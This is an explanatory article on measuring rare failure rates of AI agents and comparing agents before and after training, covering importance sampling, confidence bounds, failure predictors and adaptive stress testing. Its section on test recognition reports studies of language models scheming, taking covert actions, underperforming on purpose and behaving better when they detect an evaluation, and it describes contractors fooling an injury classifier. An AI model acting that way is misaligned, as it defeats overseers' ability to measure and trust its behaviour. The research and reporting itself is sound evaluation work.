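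In theory, the perfect score for any failure is the probability, at each moment of an episode, that the episode will end in failure. Yang and colleagues explain that this doesn't help because the perfect score at the start of an episode equals the failure rate p, which is what we are trying to measure. Training a model to predict the score requires examples of failures, and ordinary testing supplies only about one for every 1/p episodes.

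For a robot or a car, distance from a collision is a natural score. For an AI agent that might delete important data, it is easy to tell whether the failure happened but hard to measure how close the agent came. Yang and colleagues use a yes-or-no definition of failure for the final count and a separate signal to guide the search. If the failure is an agent gaining elevated permissions and then deleting data, the signal can reward issuing a delete command, with or without the permissions. A signal that also rewards harmless episodes wastes some samples, since those episodes count as zero in the estimate. A signal that misses some ways of failing is more damaging, because it steers the search away from them.

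Wang and colleagues instead learn the score from labelled examples. They use a neural network to convert each input into a list of numbers, then score the input by its closeness to known failures. They tested this on images of handwritten digits that a classifier misreads, for which plain sampling could supply the true rate. Their average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of splitting with a hand-made score, which systematically overestimated the rate. If high scores and failures don't coincide exactly, they multiply the estimated probability of a high score by precision/recall. Precision is the share of high-scoring cases that are failures, and recall is the share of failures that score high. Measuring recall takes a representative sample of real failures, which a developer of a rarely failing agent lacks.

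### How a weighted estimate goes wrong

The main danger in importance sampling is *under-coverage*, in which the proposal rarely produces some failures that matter. Suppose the self-driving car also crashes whenever a ball rolls into the road, which happens in one of every 10,000 ordinary drives. The true failure rate is now two in 10,000, but the tester knows only about fog and uses the same proposal as before.

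In about 95 out of 100 tests of 1,000 episodes, no ball appears. The tester sees around 50 crashes, all in fog, and reports a rate of one in 10,000, half the true rate, with a relative error of 14%. In the other five tests, a ball appears and causes a crash. That crash has a weight of about 2, a thousand times the weight of a crash in fog, and it raises the estimate to about 21 in 10,000, ten times the true rate. The average over all tests is still correct, but the real relative error is about 220%, the same as for 1,000 episodes of plain sampling.

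Testers often check for this problem with the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², which estimates how many equally weighted episodes the weighted sample is equivalent to. If a few large weights dominate, the effective sample size is much smaller than the number of episodes. But in the 95 tests without a ball, all 50 failures have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 50, the maximum possible. Across all the failures that can occur, including the unseen ones, the true ratio of effective to actual sample size is 1/(1 + χ²), or about 0.4%. Yang and colleagues use effective sample size to tune their proposals but warn that it can stay high while χ² is arbitrarily large.

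The estimated standard error is no safer. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that for any tolerance there is a number of episodes, the same for every problem, by which the estimated error will probably have fallen below it. That number can be astronomically large, but some problems need far more episodes than others, so a small estimated error doesn't show that the sample is large enough. They propose checking instead what share of the total weight the largest single weight carries, but they also construct a case in which that check fails. Half the natural probability sits on one of many points, and the proposal picks all the points equally often. Until the sample is about as large as the number of points, the tester will probably see only small, equal weights, so the check can pass too early.

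### How many episodes importance sampling needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis also find that the sample size needed for a rare event is roughly e^D, where D is the same divergence that the cross-entropy method minimises. With many fewer episodes, the estimate will probably be too low, and with many more it will be accurate. Under plain sampling, D is ln(1/p), so e^D is 1/p, which is about how many episodes it takes to see a first failure. In the example with fog alone, e^D is 20, so 1,000 episodes are plenty.

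Their theorem requires the ratio g*(x)/g(x) to be of similar size for nearly all failures, but here it is 10 for crashes in fog and about 10,000 for crashes caused by a ball. As a result, 1,000 episodes usually give the wrong answer, even though e^D is only about 316. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) give the exact condition in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*: the number of episodes must be large compared with the ratio for all but a negligible share of the failures that occur in normal use. Half of the failures here have a ratio of about 10,000, so the tester needs many times 10,000 episodes. They also prove that a test can produce more and more failures without the estimate becoming accurate.

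Beh and colleagues analyse failures that occur when a weighted sum of normally distributed inputs exceeds a threshold, as in the drone example but with many inputs. With the best normal proposal, the number of episodes needed hardly grows as failures become rarer. In practice the tester has to learn the direction in which failures lie, and if the learned direction stays off by a fixed angle, D grows without limit as failures become rarer. They also conjecture that when a test is large enough for plain sampling to work, plain sampling may converge faster than even the best normal proposal, because that proposal occasionally produces very large weights.

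Long episodes make large weights more likely because the weight is the product of the ratios at each step. If the natural distribution makes each event 1.1 times as likely as the proposal does, the weight after 200 steps is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. Even if the ratio at each step is equally likely to be 1.1 or 0.9 under the proposal, the number of episodes needed rises by a factor of 1.01²⁰⁰, about 7, for 200 steps and by a factor of about 21,000 for 1,000 steps. A tester can limit this by steering only a few steps, or only the starting situation. Capping the weights at a maximum value reduces the variance but biases the estimate downwards.

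Mixing the natural distribution into the proposal limits the weights without adding bias. If a fraction 1 − α of the episodes comes from the natural distribution, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). In the fog example, half the episodes are ordinary drives, so no weight is above 2. This technique is called *defensive importance sampling*. It limits how much a single unexpected failure can distort the estimate, but it does not make the ball appear more often.

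### Upper bounds for weighted estimates

The limit on the weights also makes an upper confidence bound possible. The exact binomial bound doesn't apply here, because it is for counts of failures and not for sums of weights. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, prove that with probability at least 1 − β,

p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1))

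where V is the sample variance of the weighted results and W is the largest possible weight. The bound holds for any finite number of episodes. It assumes that the draws are independent, that the tester can compute the probability of each episode under both distributions, and that the judge of failures is correct. It does not assume that the proposal covers every type of failure.

This protection loosens the bound. At 95% confidence, the last term is about 8.6W/n, and W is never below 1, so the bound cannot be lower than about 8.6/n, compared with 3/n for plain sampling that finds no failures. In the fog example, with 1,000 episodes and a W of 2, the estimate is one in 10,000 and the bound is 1.7%, about 170 times higher. At 200,000 episodes, the bound would be about 1.9 in 10,000. Plain sampling would typically see 20 failures in the same number of episodes and give a tighter bound of 1.5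 in 10,000. The weighted bound becomes tighter than the plain one only after about a million episodes.

The formula accounts for only part of this. Half of the 1,000 episodes were ordinary drives, and 500 drives without a crash are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6% in ordinary conditions, whatever happened in fog. An upper bound on the total failure rate has to cover all of normal use, including the parts where the tester has few episodes, so it can be high even when the relative error on the failures the proposal reaches is small.

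Dietrich and colleagues tested their bound on two failures far more common than one in 10,000. A car-braking simulation ended in a collision 0.85% of the time, and a simulated quadrotor left its permitted range of heights about 1.37% of the time. After a million quadrotor simulations, their bound at 99.9999% confidence was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for the ordinary binomial bound. These results confirm that the method works for failures of about one in 100, but they do not show an advantage at one in 10,000 or below.

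The number of runs needed falls much further if the tester can prove that failures never happen anywhere else. Ray and Thakkar calculate that if symbolic reasoning proves a program correct everywhere except in a region of probability w, testers need to sample only inside that region, and the number of clean runs they need falls by a factor of 1/w. If the car's developer could prove that it never crashes outside fog, 3,000 clean drives in fog would put the total rate below one in a million. Such proofs are feasible for some conventional programs, but they are generally out of reach for an agent controlled by a large neural network.

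Other guarantees require assumptions about the proposal. According to *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026), earlier finite-sample analyses of a common variant that divides by the sum of the weights assumed limits on the weights' moments, which restricts how often very large weights occur. *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (2026) proves bounds that hold even when χ² is infinite, as long as another measure of the distance between the proposal and the natural distribution is finite. To use such a bound for a safety claim, a tester would have to establish an upper limit on that distance in advance, because the sample can't reveal failures that the proposal has missed.

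Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee for splitting that holds even if the tester stops early. If the estimate at each stage is, on average, no higher than that stage's true probability, then with 95% confidence the running estimate is at most 20 times the true value at every stage. This protects against greatly overstating a failure rate, but it doesn't give an upper limit on the rate, which a developer needs to show that a failure has become rare.

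## Comparing the same agent before and after training

Training can change the situations in which an agent fails, so a proposal that fits the old agent's failures may miss the new agent's. The comparison can then be badly wrong even if the estimate for the old agent is almost exact.

### When training moves the failures

Suppose an agent always fails in situation A, which makes up one in 10,000 episodes in normal use, and never fails otherwise. After retraining, it handles A but always fails in situation B, which makes up one in 50,000 episodes. Training has cut the failure rate fivefold, so the true rate ratio is 0.2.

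The tester knows about A but not B. The tester uses a proposal that samples A half the time and the natural distribution the other half, and runs each agent for 10,000 episodes. The old agent fails about 5,000 times. Each failure has a weight of about 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is one in 10,000, with a relative error of 1%.

The new agent fails only if B turns up among the roughly 5,000 natural episodes, and B turns up there 0.1 times on average. The proposal makes B half as likely as in normal use, so each failure on B has a weight of 2 and adds 2/10,000 to the estimate.

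| Failures by the new agent | Share of tests | Estimated rate | What training appears to have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 0 | eliminated the failure |
| 1 | 9.0% | 1 in 5,000 | doubled the rate |
| 2 or more | 0.5% | 1 in 2,500 or higher | at least quadrupled the rate |

As with the ball in the road, the estimate averages the correct one in 50,000, but no single test can give a figure close to that. Yang and colleagues judge their estimators by how close 95% of repeated runs come to the true rate, rather than by their average error, because a limited number of runs may miss the rare, large errors that dominate an average.

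A tester who sees no failures knows only that about 5,000 natural episodes passed. This puts the new agent's rate below 6 in 10,000, a bound six times the old agent's rate. Plain sampling works better here because the first test already put the old rate at about one in 10,000, as long as the old agent has no failures outside A. The developer therefore only has to show that the new rate is lower. At most two failures in 63,000 natural episodes would show this at 95% confidence, and the new agent has an 87% chance of staying within that limit.

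The tester could also fit a new proposal to the new agent, but would have to find B first. The old agent's record can't show where B is, because the old agent never failed there. Uesato and colleagues used earlier, weaker versions of their humanoid agents to learn where the agents were likely to fall, but they acknowledge that this approach is insufficient if the agent under test fails in ways very unlike the earlier failures. If a search does find B, the tester can use a proposal that samples from A, B and the natural distribution a third of the time each. With 10,000 episodes per agent, this proposal estimates both rates with a relative error of about 1.4%.

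The new proposal solves the problem of B, but it can still miss failures that nobody has found. Suppose training also made the agent fail in situation C, which makes up one in 10,000 episodes, so that the new agent fails slightly more often than the old one. C has only a 28% chance of appearing among the roughly 3,300 natural episodes. In the other 72% of tests, the tester sees thousands of failures with equal weights and reports a fivefold improvement.

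Testers can still detect large regressions with natural episodes. Uesato and colleagues suggest running natural episodes alongside importance sampling and using the estimate from the natural episodes if they include at least several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing. With 5,000 natural episodes, the tester can expect five failures only if the new agent fails about once in 1,000 episodes, ten times as often as the old one.

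Fitting a separate proposal to each agent also tends to bias the comparison in favour of the trained agent. The failures that remain after training are usually harder to find, so the same amount of searching covers a smaller share of them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, similarly warns that in its audits of misbehaviour in simulated settings, rates may differ across models partly because it did not find the version of the setup most likely to make each model fail.

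### Testing both agents on the same situations

A tester who controls the situations can give both agents the same ones. This *paired testing* rules out differences in the mix of situations and can also save episodes. Cases where both agents pass or both fail do not help to tell them apart, so the coin test for two rates applies only to cases where one agent fails and the other passes. The developer needs at least five of these cases.

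With n situations, the variance of the difference between the two estimated rates is approximately

(p₀ + p₁ − 2p_both)/n

where p_both is the probability that both agents fail in the same situation. With separate tests, the variance is (p₀ + p₁)/n, so pairing saves episodes only to the extent that the agents' failures overlap.

Suppose training halves a failure rate of one in 10,000 by fixing half of the situations in which the agent failed, without causing failures in other situations. Separate tests need about 390,000 episodes per agent for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, while paired tests need about 134,000. In the example with A and B, pairing doesn't reduce the number of episodes needed, because the two agents never fail in the same situation.

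Pairing also helps little when failures depend mostly on chance. If a language model gives a bad answer about once in 10,000 attempts, whatever the request, the old and new versions will almost never fail on the same request. In a simulator, the tester can give both agents the same random events, such as gusts of wind. But once the agents start to act differently, the same gust hits them in different positions.

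Combining pairing with a poorly fitted proposal can be misleading. If both agents face the same 10,000 episodes from the proposal that picks A half the time, the old agent alone fails in about 5,000 of them, and the new agent usually fails in none. The coin test would then show an overwhelming improvement even if the new agent failed twice as often as the old one in normal use, because the test ignores the episodes' weights.

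### Reporting the best of many versions

Developers rarely compare just one new agent with the old one. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions, all with the old agent's failure rate of one in 10,000, and tests each for 50,000 episodes. Each version will fail five times on average, but the version with the fewest failures will have only about 1.4 on average. If the developer reports that version's score, the failure rate will appear to have fallen 3.6-fold, to one in 36,000, when it is still one in 10,000. If the versions do differ, the one with the fewest failures is probably better than most, but its score still overstates how good it is.

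The simplest remedy is to test the chosen version again on fresh episodes and report only the second result. Alternatively, the developer can divide the 5% error allowance among the twenty versions, which doubles the upper bound after a test with no failures from 3/n to 6/n. Retesting takes fewer extra episodes, because only one version needs them. Uesato and colleagues note that even their separate measurement of the 50 saved humanoids was so noisy that an ideal selection method might not have picked the version that scored best on it.

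The same bias arises when a developer uses the test results to decide when to stop training or which settings to keep. After enough rounds, the test set is in effect part of the training.

### Testing with the search that supplied the training failures

A developer who searches for failures, trains on them and then repeats the same search will usually find fewer. This shows that the agent improved on the failures the search can reach, but it may have others that the search misses. Holding back some failures for the final test doesn't solve this, because they came from the same search.

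Replay tests by Uesato and colleagues gave uneven results. For the median humanoid, replaying the poses that had caused falls in training produced a new fall after about 10,000 episodes, far sooner than plain sampling, but for one humanoid it took about 220,000. The racing car had trained on harder tracks, so fewer than 20 of the tracks available for replay could occur in the natural distribution. The car crashed on none of them, although it still crashed in normal use.

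Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured the effect of training both by searching for failures and by testing on ordinary inputs in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They trained a classifier to block a language model's story continuations if they injured a character, and a failure was an injury that the classifier let through. After training a baseline classifier, they ran three rounds of adversarial training, in which a model is trained on inputs that people or programs have found to fool it. The inputs came from contractors who wrote them by hand, from a language model that paraphrased the contractors' examples, and from contractors using a tool that suggested word substitutions.

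The classifier became harder to fool. Contractors with the tool needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the baseline classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44.

The researchers found no improvement on ordinary inputs. They collected 100,033 new story snippets without selecting for injuries, and human labellers judged 2,447 of them injurious. The baseline and final classifiers each missed two of these, and the two intermediate versions missed three and two. All the classifiers judged the same snippets, so this was a paired test, but the baseline and final versions could disagree on at most four injurious snippets, one fewer than the coin test needs. If the two counts are treated as results from separate tests, they are compatible with anything from a fourteenfold fall in the failure rate to a fourteenfold rise.

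Attacks that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that training did not create most of its remaining failures. This is useful evidence against the kind of change in the A and B example, but it covers only failures that the same contractors could find with the same tool.

Ziegler, writing as dmz, was later more critical in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). He wrote that adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random samples, and that the team regretted the positive tone of its original announcement. He suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise telltale signs of the contractors' examples, without becoming more reliable elsewhere. After publication, a colleague took about 40 minutes with the tool to write a story in which a character's eyes explode but which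 the classifier let through. It had put the probability of an injury at 0.10%.

### When a model recognises the test

A language model may behave better during a test because it has recognised that it is being tested. This *test recognition* biases a single estimate, and it also biases a before-and-after comparison if training makes the model better at recognising tests.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports a joint study with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. Scheming means pretending to share the developer's goals while secretly pursuing others. The researchers measured scheming through covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained versions of OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting.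 They then tested the models in more than 180 environments, which different researchers had built independently of the training environments to avoid testing the models on what they had trained on.

The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, about a thirtyfold reduction in each. These rates come from situations designed to provoke covert actions, not from normal use. On conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, the same training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI cautions that the two results come from different methods and are not directly comparable, and says it doesn't fully understand why the second reduction was smaller.

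Test recognition is one possible reason. The trained models mentioned being evaluated more often, and the researchers checked whether this affected their behaviour by editing the models' written reasoning. Covert actions increased when they removed remarks about evaluation and decreased when they added such remarks.

A simple model shows how much of the improvement recognition could explain. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and let s be the share of its would-be failures in which it does so. If it never mistakes normal use for a test, the measured failure rate is (1 − s) times the real one, so

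measured rate ratio = true rate ratio × (1 − s₁)/(1 − s₀)

where s₀ and s₁ are the shares before and after training. If s rises from 20% to 90% and nothing else changes, the measured rate falls eightfold while the real rate stays the same. To explain the whole fall in o3's covert actions, s would have to reach at least 97%. If it rose from zero to 80%, the real improvement would be between six- and sevenfold. So recognition probably does not account for the entire drop, but it could account for a large part of it.

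*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a follow-up that OpenAI published with Apollo in March 2026, traced some of the models' recognition of tests to ordinary training. During part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This training aimed at general capabilities and included no alignment tests.

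The follow-up also found that a model that talks more about graders and oversight does not reliably behave better. In a test that pressures the model to falsify a log, bad actions fell from 95.2% before safety training to 0.7% in the released model, and reasoning about oversight or rewards fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model had become more honest or had stopped writing down what it was thinking. In a test of whether the model would deliberately underperform, such reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and bad actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. A developer therefore can't correct a measured failure rate just by adjusting for how often the model mentions a test.

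A model may also recognise a test without showing it in its answer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models with public weights using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe separated test prompts from real user conversations better than chance in every model, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the probe's scores barely correlated with the signs that did appear. The probe may partly have detected differences in style between benchmark questions and ordinary chat, so this doesn't prove that the models believed they were being tested. In the larger of two models with checkpoints from each stage of training, the share of answers with some sign of awareness rose from 0.9% before fine-tuning to 6.1% at the end. The versions of a model before and after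 training can therefore differ in test recognition even if nobody intended to change it.

Researchers can also change a model's activations directly. In one case described in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), Anthropic's tests of one of its models found almost no misbehaviour, but misbehaviour increased when researchers suppressed activations associated with test recognition. Another approach is to change what the model believes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues do this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) because a model can produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons. They cite an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of every level and learned to run to the right without looking for the coin.

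More realistic tests should reduce the bias, but they can change the measured rate in either direction. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes work by Lindner and colleagues on agents built on Google's Gemini models, in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges towards misbehaviour reduced measured sabotage to near zero. Artificial tests can therefore overstate a failure rate by pushing a model into misbehaviour, or understate it because the model recognises the test. The same paper reports that when tests replay the openings of real user conversations, models think they are being tested about as often as they do in real use. Tests of some failures may not be able to reach this realism. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that many dangerous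 failures can occur only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in practice, so the task itself may reveal the test.

Evaluators have started to limit their claims because models can recognise tests. Heidari and colleagues recount that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether one leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned so frequently that it was being tested that the results would have been unreliable. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that test recognition may have weakened the results of the report's alignment assessment.

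### When the failure detector makes mistakes

Even if a model behaves naturally, the judge of failures can be wrong. For rare failures in language models, the judge is often an automatic detector, because nobody can read a million conversations. Let f be the share of harmless episodes that the detector wrongly flags and c the share of real failures that it catches. With a true failure rate of p, the share of episodes it flags is

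m = cp + f(1 − p)

Suppose the failure rate p is one in 100,000, and the detector catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags one harmless episode in 1,000. A million episodes contain about ten failures. The detector catches about nine of them and also flags about 1,000 harmless episodes. If the developer treats every flag as a failure, the estimated rate is about one in 1,000, a hundred times too high.

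If training cuts the failure rate tenfold, the expected number of flags per million episodes falls from about 1,009 to 1,001, while each count typically varies by about 32 by chance. The developer would need about 190 million episodes per agent to detect the improvement from the flags with 80% power, compared with about a million with a perfect detector.

In principle, the developer can solve the equation for p, which gives (m − f)/(c − f), but this requires knowing f extremely accurately. If retraining makes the agent's answers slightly longer and the false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 0.101%, that adds ten flags per million, as many as the old agent's real failures.

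About 1,000 episodes per million are flagged, which is few enough to check by hand, and checking them removes most of the false alarms. But the reviewers have to be very accurate, because wrongly confirming 1% of the false alarms would add ten false failures to the nine real ones. Ziegler and colleagues had two people label each snippet and a third settle disagreements, but two wrong labels among the 97,586 harmless snippets could account for both misses they counted for the final classifier.

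Reviewing flags also doesn't catch failures that the detector misses, and training can change how many it misses. If the detector catches 90% of the old agent's failures but only 45% of the new agent's, because the new agent's failures are subtler, the confirmed count halves even though the failure rate is the same. To check for this, reviewers would have to read episodes that the detector did not flag. If they read 10,000 of them and found no failures, the rate of missed failures could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which is thirty times the rate the developer is trying to measure. Planting known failures among the episodes takes less work, but it tests the detector only on the types of failure that someone thought to plant.

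OpenAI ran a detector on a sample of recent Codex conversations to find reasoning about graders and oversight, then manually reviewed the conversations it flagged. Reviewers confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01% of the sample. If they judged the flagged conversations correctly, the true share is at least about that high, within sampling error. To show that a later model reasons this way less often, OpenAI would also need to know how many cases the detector missed for each model.

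Importance sampling doesn't avoid false alarms either. In the example with A and B, a detector that wrongly flags one harmless episode in 1,000 would flag about five of the 5,000 natural episodes. Each has a weight of 2, so together they would add one in 1,000 to each agent's estimated rate, which is ten times the old agent's true rate.

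## Searching for failures in simulated agents

Simulators avoid the problem of unreliable judges, because a simple program can check whether a robot fell or a car hit a wall. Uesato and colleagues used simulators to compare an estimate that needs fewer runs with the true failure rate, both for the standing humanoid and for a racing car in TORCS, a driving simulator.

The car drives on a new, randomly generated track in each episode and fails if it hits a wall. The humanoid starts from one of about 60 million poses recorded while another agent was standing successfully, so it should be possible to stay upright from any of them. In both tasks the tester controls only the starting situation, and what happens next depends on the agent and on chance.

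### Learning from weaker agents

The method relies on a *failure predictor*, a neural network that estimates the probability that the agent will fail from a given starting situation. Training it requires many examples of failures. Collecting just 100 falls from the finished humanoid would take about 11 million episodes, far more than were used to train the humanoid.

Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the predictor on episodes recorded while the agent was still learning and failed more often. Each record contains the starting situation, the outcome, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the training procedure was adding to the agent's actions. They discarded the earliest episodes, in which the agent failed very often, and kept the last 200,000 for the humanoid and the last 150,000 for the car.

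They justify this with a simplified case in which the probability of failure is the product of two parts, one for how dangerous the situation x is and one for how weak that version of the agent is:

h(x, version) = s(x) × k(version)

If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, the predictor gets enough failures to learn s(x) from a hundredth as many episodes. The records contain little information about k for the final version, but choosing test situations doesn't require it. Since k multiplies every prediction by the same number, it doesn't change how dangerous one situation looks relative to another.

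### Why the best proposal follows a square root

A tester who only wants to find a failure, and who has a perfect predictor of failure, can find one fastest by repeatedly running the agent from the situation where it is most likely to fail. Because real predictors make errors, Uesato and colleagues drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses from the natural distribution, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this with fresh candidates until the agent failed.

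Measuring the failure rate takes importance sampling. With f and g again standing for the natural distribution and the proposal, let h(x) be the probability that the agent fails from situation x. An episode adds f(x)/g(x) to the estimate if the agent fails and nothing otherwise. The average square of this contribution is

Σ g(x) h(x) [f(x)/g(x)]² = Σ f(x)² h(x)/g(x)

The average contribution is p for any valid proposal, so the proposal with the smallest average square also has the smallest variance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum on the right is at least (Σ f(x)√h(x))², and it reaches that minimum when g(x) is proportional to f(x)√h(x). If chance plays no part, h(x) is either 0 or 1 and equals its own square root, so the best g(x) is the ideal proposal from the earlier discussion of importance sampling.

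Suppose an agent always fails from situation A, which makes up one in a million natural episodes, and fails 1% of the time from situation B, which makes up one in 10,000. Each situation causes an average of one failure per million episodes. A tester who samples in proportion to the failures picks A and B equally often and needs about 4,950 episodes to estimate the overall failure rate with a relative error of 10%. Sampling in natural proportions, where B is sampled a hundred times as often as A, takes the same number of episodes. Under the square-root rule, the tester picks B ten times as often as A and needs about 2,900.

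Uesato and colleagues sample from this proposal as follows:

1. Draw a situation from the natural distribution and compute its predicted failure probability ĥ(x).
2. Keep it with probability √ĥ(x). Otherwise discard it and draw another.
3. Run the agent from the situation. If it fails, add 1/√ĥ(x) to a running total.
4. After n runs, divide the total by n and multiply by the average of √ĥ(x) over a very large number of natural situations.

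Step 2 is called *rejection sampling*. It is efficient here because drawing and scoring a situation takes far less computing than running the agent. Step 4 corrects for the number of situations discarded, without running the agent again. The estimate is unbiased as long as the predictor's output is always above zero, and a better predictor makes it more precise.

### Results for the car and the humanoid

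| | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, plain sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, plain sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents for each task. The last two give the number of episodes after which 95% of repeated estimates fell within a factor of three of the true rate. For the median humanoid, finding one fall by plain sampling took 77 hours of computing on average. With the predictor it took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

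The predictor made finding a fall about 3,100 times faster, but measuring the fall rate only 34 times faster. A search can succeed by exploiting one weak spot, while an accurate estimate has to include all of them in the right proportions.

The estimates are strong evidence that this approach can measure a rate of around one in 100,000, because Uesato and colleagues checked them against 20 million natural episodes. They also argue that the results show good coverage, since a badly undersampled type of failure would have produced enormous weights and unstable estimates. This argument depends on repeating the estimate many times and knowing the true rate, so it doesn't help a developer who runs the method once on a new agent.

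An error of up to a factor of three is also too large for most claims of improvement. If the estimates for the old and new agents can each be off by that much, their ratio can be off by a factor of nine. With 15,000 episodes per humanoid, only a measured improvement of more than ninefold would rule out that nothing had changed.

Uesato and colleagues did not compare their method of learning from weaker agents with the cross-entropy method or splitting, because both need a graded score and the experiments used only pass or fail. The height of the humanoid's head might have served as a graded score, so the results don't show that their method beats the other two on this task.

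### What the experiments showed about training

The same estimator helped choose among the 50 saved versions of the humanoid, most of which had tied under plain sampling. The predictor quickly identified the weaker versions. In a separate measurement on natural episodes, the version it selected fell less than a third as often as the one plain sampling selected. A developer could therefore make failures rarer just by choosing better among existing versions. Uesato and colleagues describe this selection as an extremely simple form of adversarial training.

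They think the failure rate rose and fell during training because the agent met too few failures under plain sampling. Changing the training data helped. They trained the car on tracks with sharper turns, and they filled half of every humanoid training batch with recordings of another agent standing, which cut the humanoid's rate of falls to about a quarter.

A third change needed no training. Crashes roughly halved when, during testing, the car always took the action to which its network gave the highest probability, instead of choosing at random according to the network's probabilities. A developer who changes this setting between the two tests could mistake its effect for an effect of training.

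### Whether weak and strong agents fail alike

The method assumes that the agent under test fails in ways related to the failures of its weaker versions. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold, but they argue that even an imperfect search improves on plain sampling, which would probably find no failures in a practical number of episodes. They add that a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate the probability of failure, which makes it less likely to miss a dangerous situation.

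By the paper's own argument, multiplying every prediction by the same number changes nothing, so a predictor that overestimates every situation by the same factor gives no protection. Overestimation helps only if it is greatest where the predictor has the least information. The humanoid's predictor meets this condition. It compares a pose with the 32 most similar poses on record and averages their outcomes, giving closer matches more weight. If none is close, its prediction moves towards 50%, so the tester will sample unfamiliar poses often.

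This design does not help when the final agent fails in a situation that weaker versions met often and handled well. The predictor has many records of success in that situation, so it gives it a low score. Versions from a single training run may rarely differ in this way. The risk is greater after retraining aimed at a particular failure, because the records then describe an agent whose weaknesses the developer has since tried to change.

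### Adaptive stress testing

Uesato and colleagues control only the starting situation. In *adaptive stress testing*, the tester also controls chance events during the episode, using a second agent, the adversary, that learns to make the tested agent fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, an aircraft system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. A failure was a near-collision, meaning two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

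The adversary learns by reinforcement learning. At each step it chooses a disturbance, such as a turn or climb by one of the pilots, and receives the logarithm of that disturbance's natural probability as its reward. An episode that ends in failure earns a large bonus, and any other episode incurs a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure earns the highest total reward. Without the probability term, the adversary could earn the bonus through absurd behaviour, such as a driver swerving head-on into another car at the last moment.

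The ACAS X prototype was a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so the adversary could not observe the full situation or set the disturbances directly. Instead, it chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator using Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more runs on the promising branches of a tree of choices. Across 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated runs each, it found a near-collision in 18. Plain sampling found none in a comparison with equal computing time.

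The 18% is not a failure rate, because Lee and colleagues drew the starting positions from encounters that were likely to lead to a near-collision, and a longer search would probably have found near-collisions in more of them. For the other 82 encounters, they could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed it.

The probability the method assigns to a failure isn't a failure rate either. One near-collision had a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which Lee and colleagues call an unnormalised measure of how likely it is. A density depends on the units of the disturbances, and a longer encounter multiplies more densities together, so the results for encounters of different lengths are hard to compare.

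Even an exact probability for the most likely failure could be far below the failure rate, which is the sum of the probabilities of all failing sequences of events. Suppose an agent fails through one sequence with a probability of one in a million, and through 10,000 other sequences with a probability of one in 100 million each. Its failure rate is about one in 10,000. The search returns only the most likely sequence, and training that eliminates it lowers the failure rate by only about 1%.

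Lee and colleagues also developed a version for comparing two systems. It runs both in parallel with the same seeds and rewards the adversary when one fails and the other doesn't. This is useful after retraining because it searches directly for failures that the new agent has and the old one lacked. The researchers used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS. They searched 2,700 encounters for failures that only ACAS X had, then for failures that only TCAS had, keeping the ten best results per encounter each time. They found 28 near-collisions that only ACAS X suffered and 39 that only TCAS suffered.

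They consider this reassuring because plain simulations also show ACAS X to be safer. But the counts are weak evidence about failure rates. The 28 came from only 10 starting encounters and the 39 from 22, so many of them are variations on the same event. The counts also depend on how easily the search could find each system's failures.

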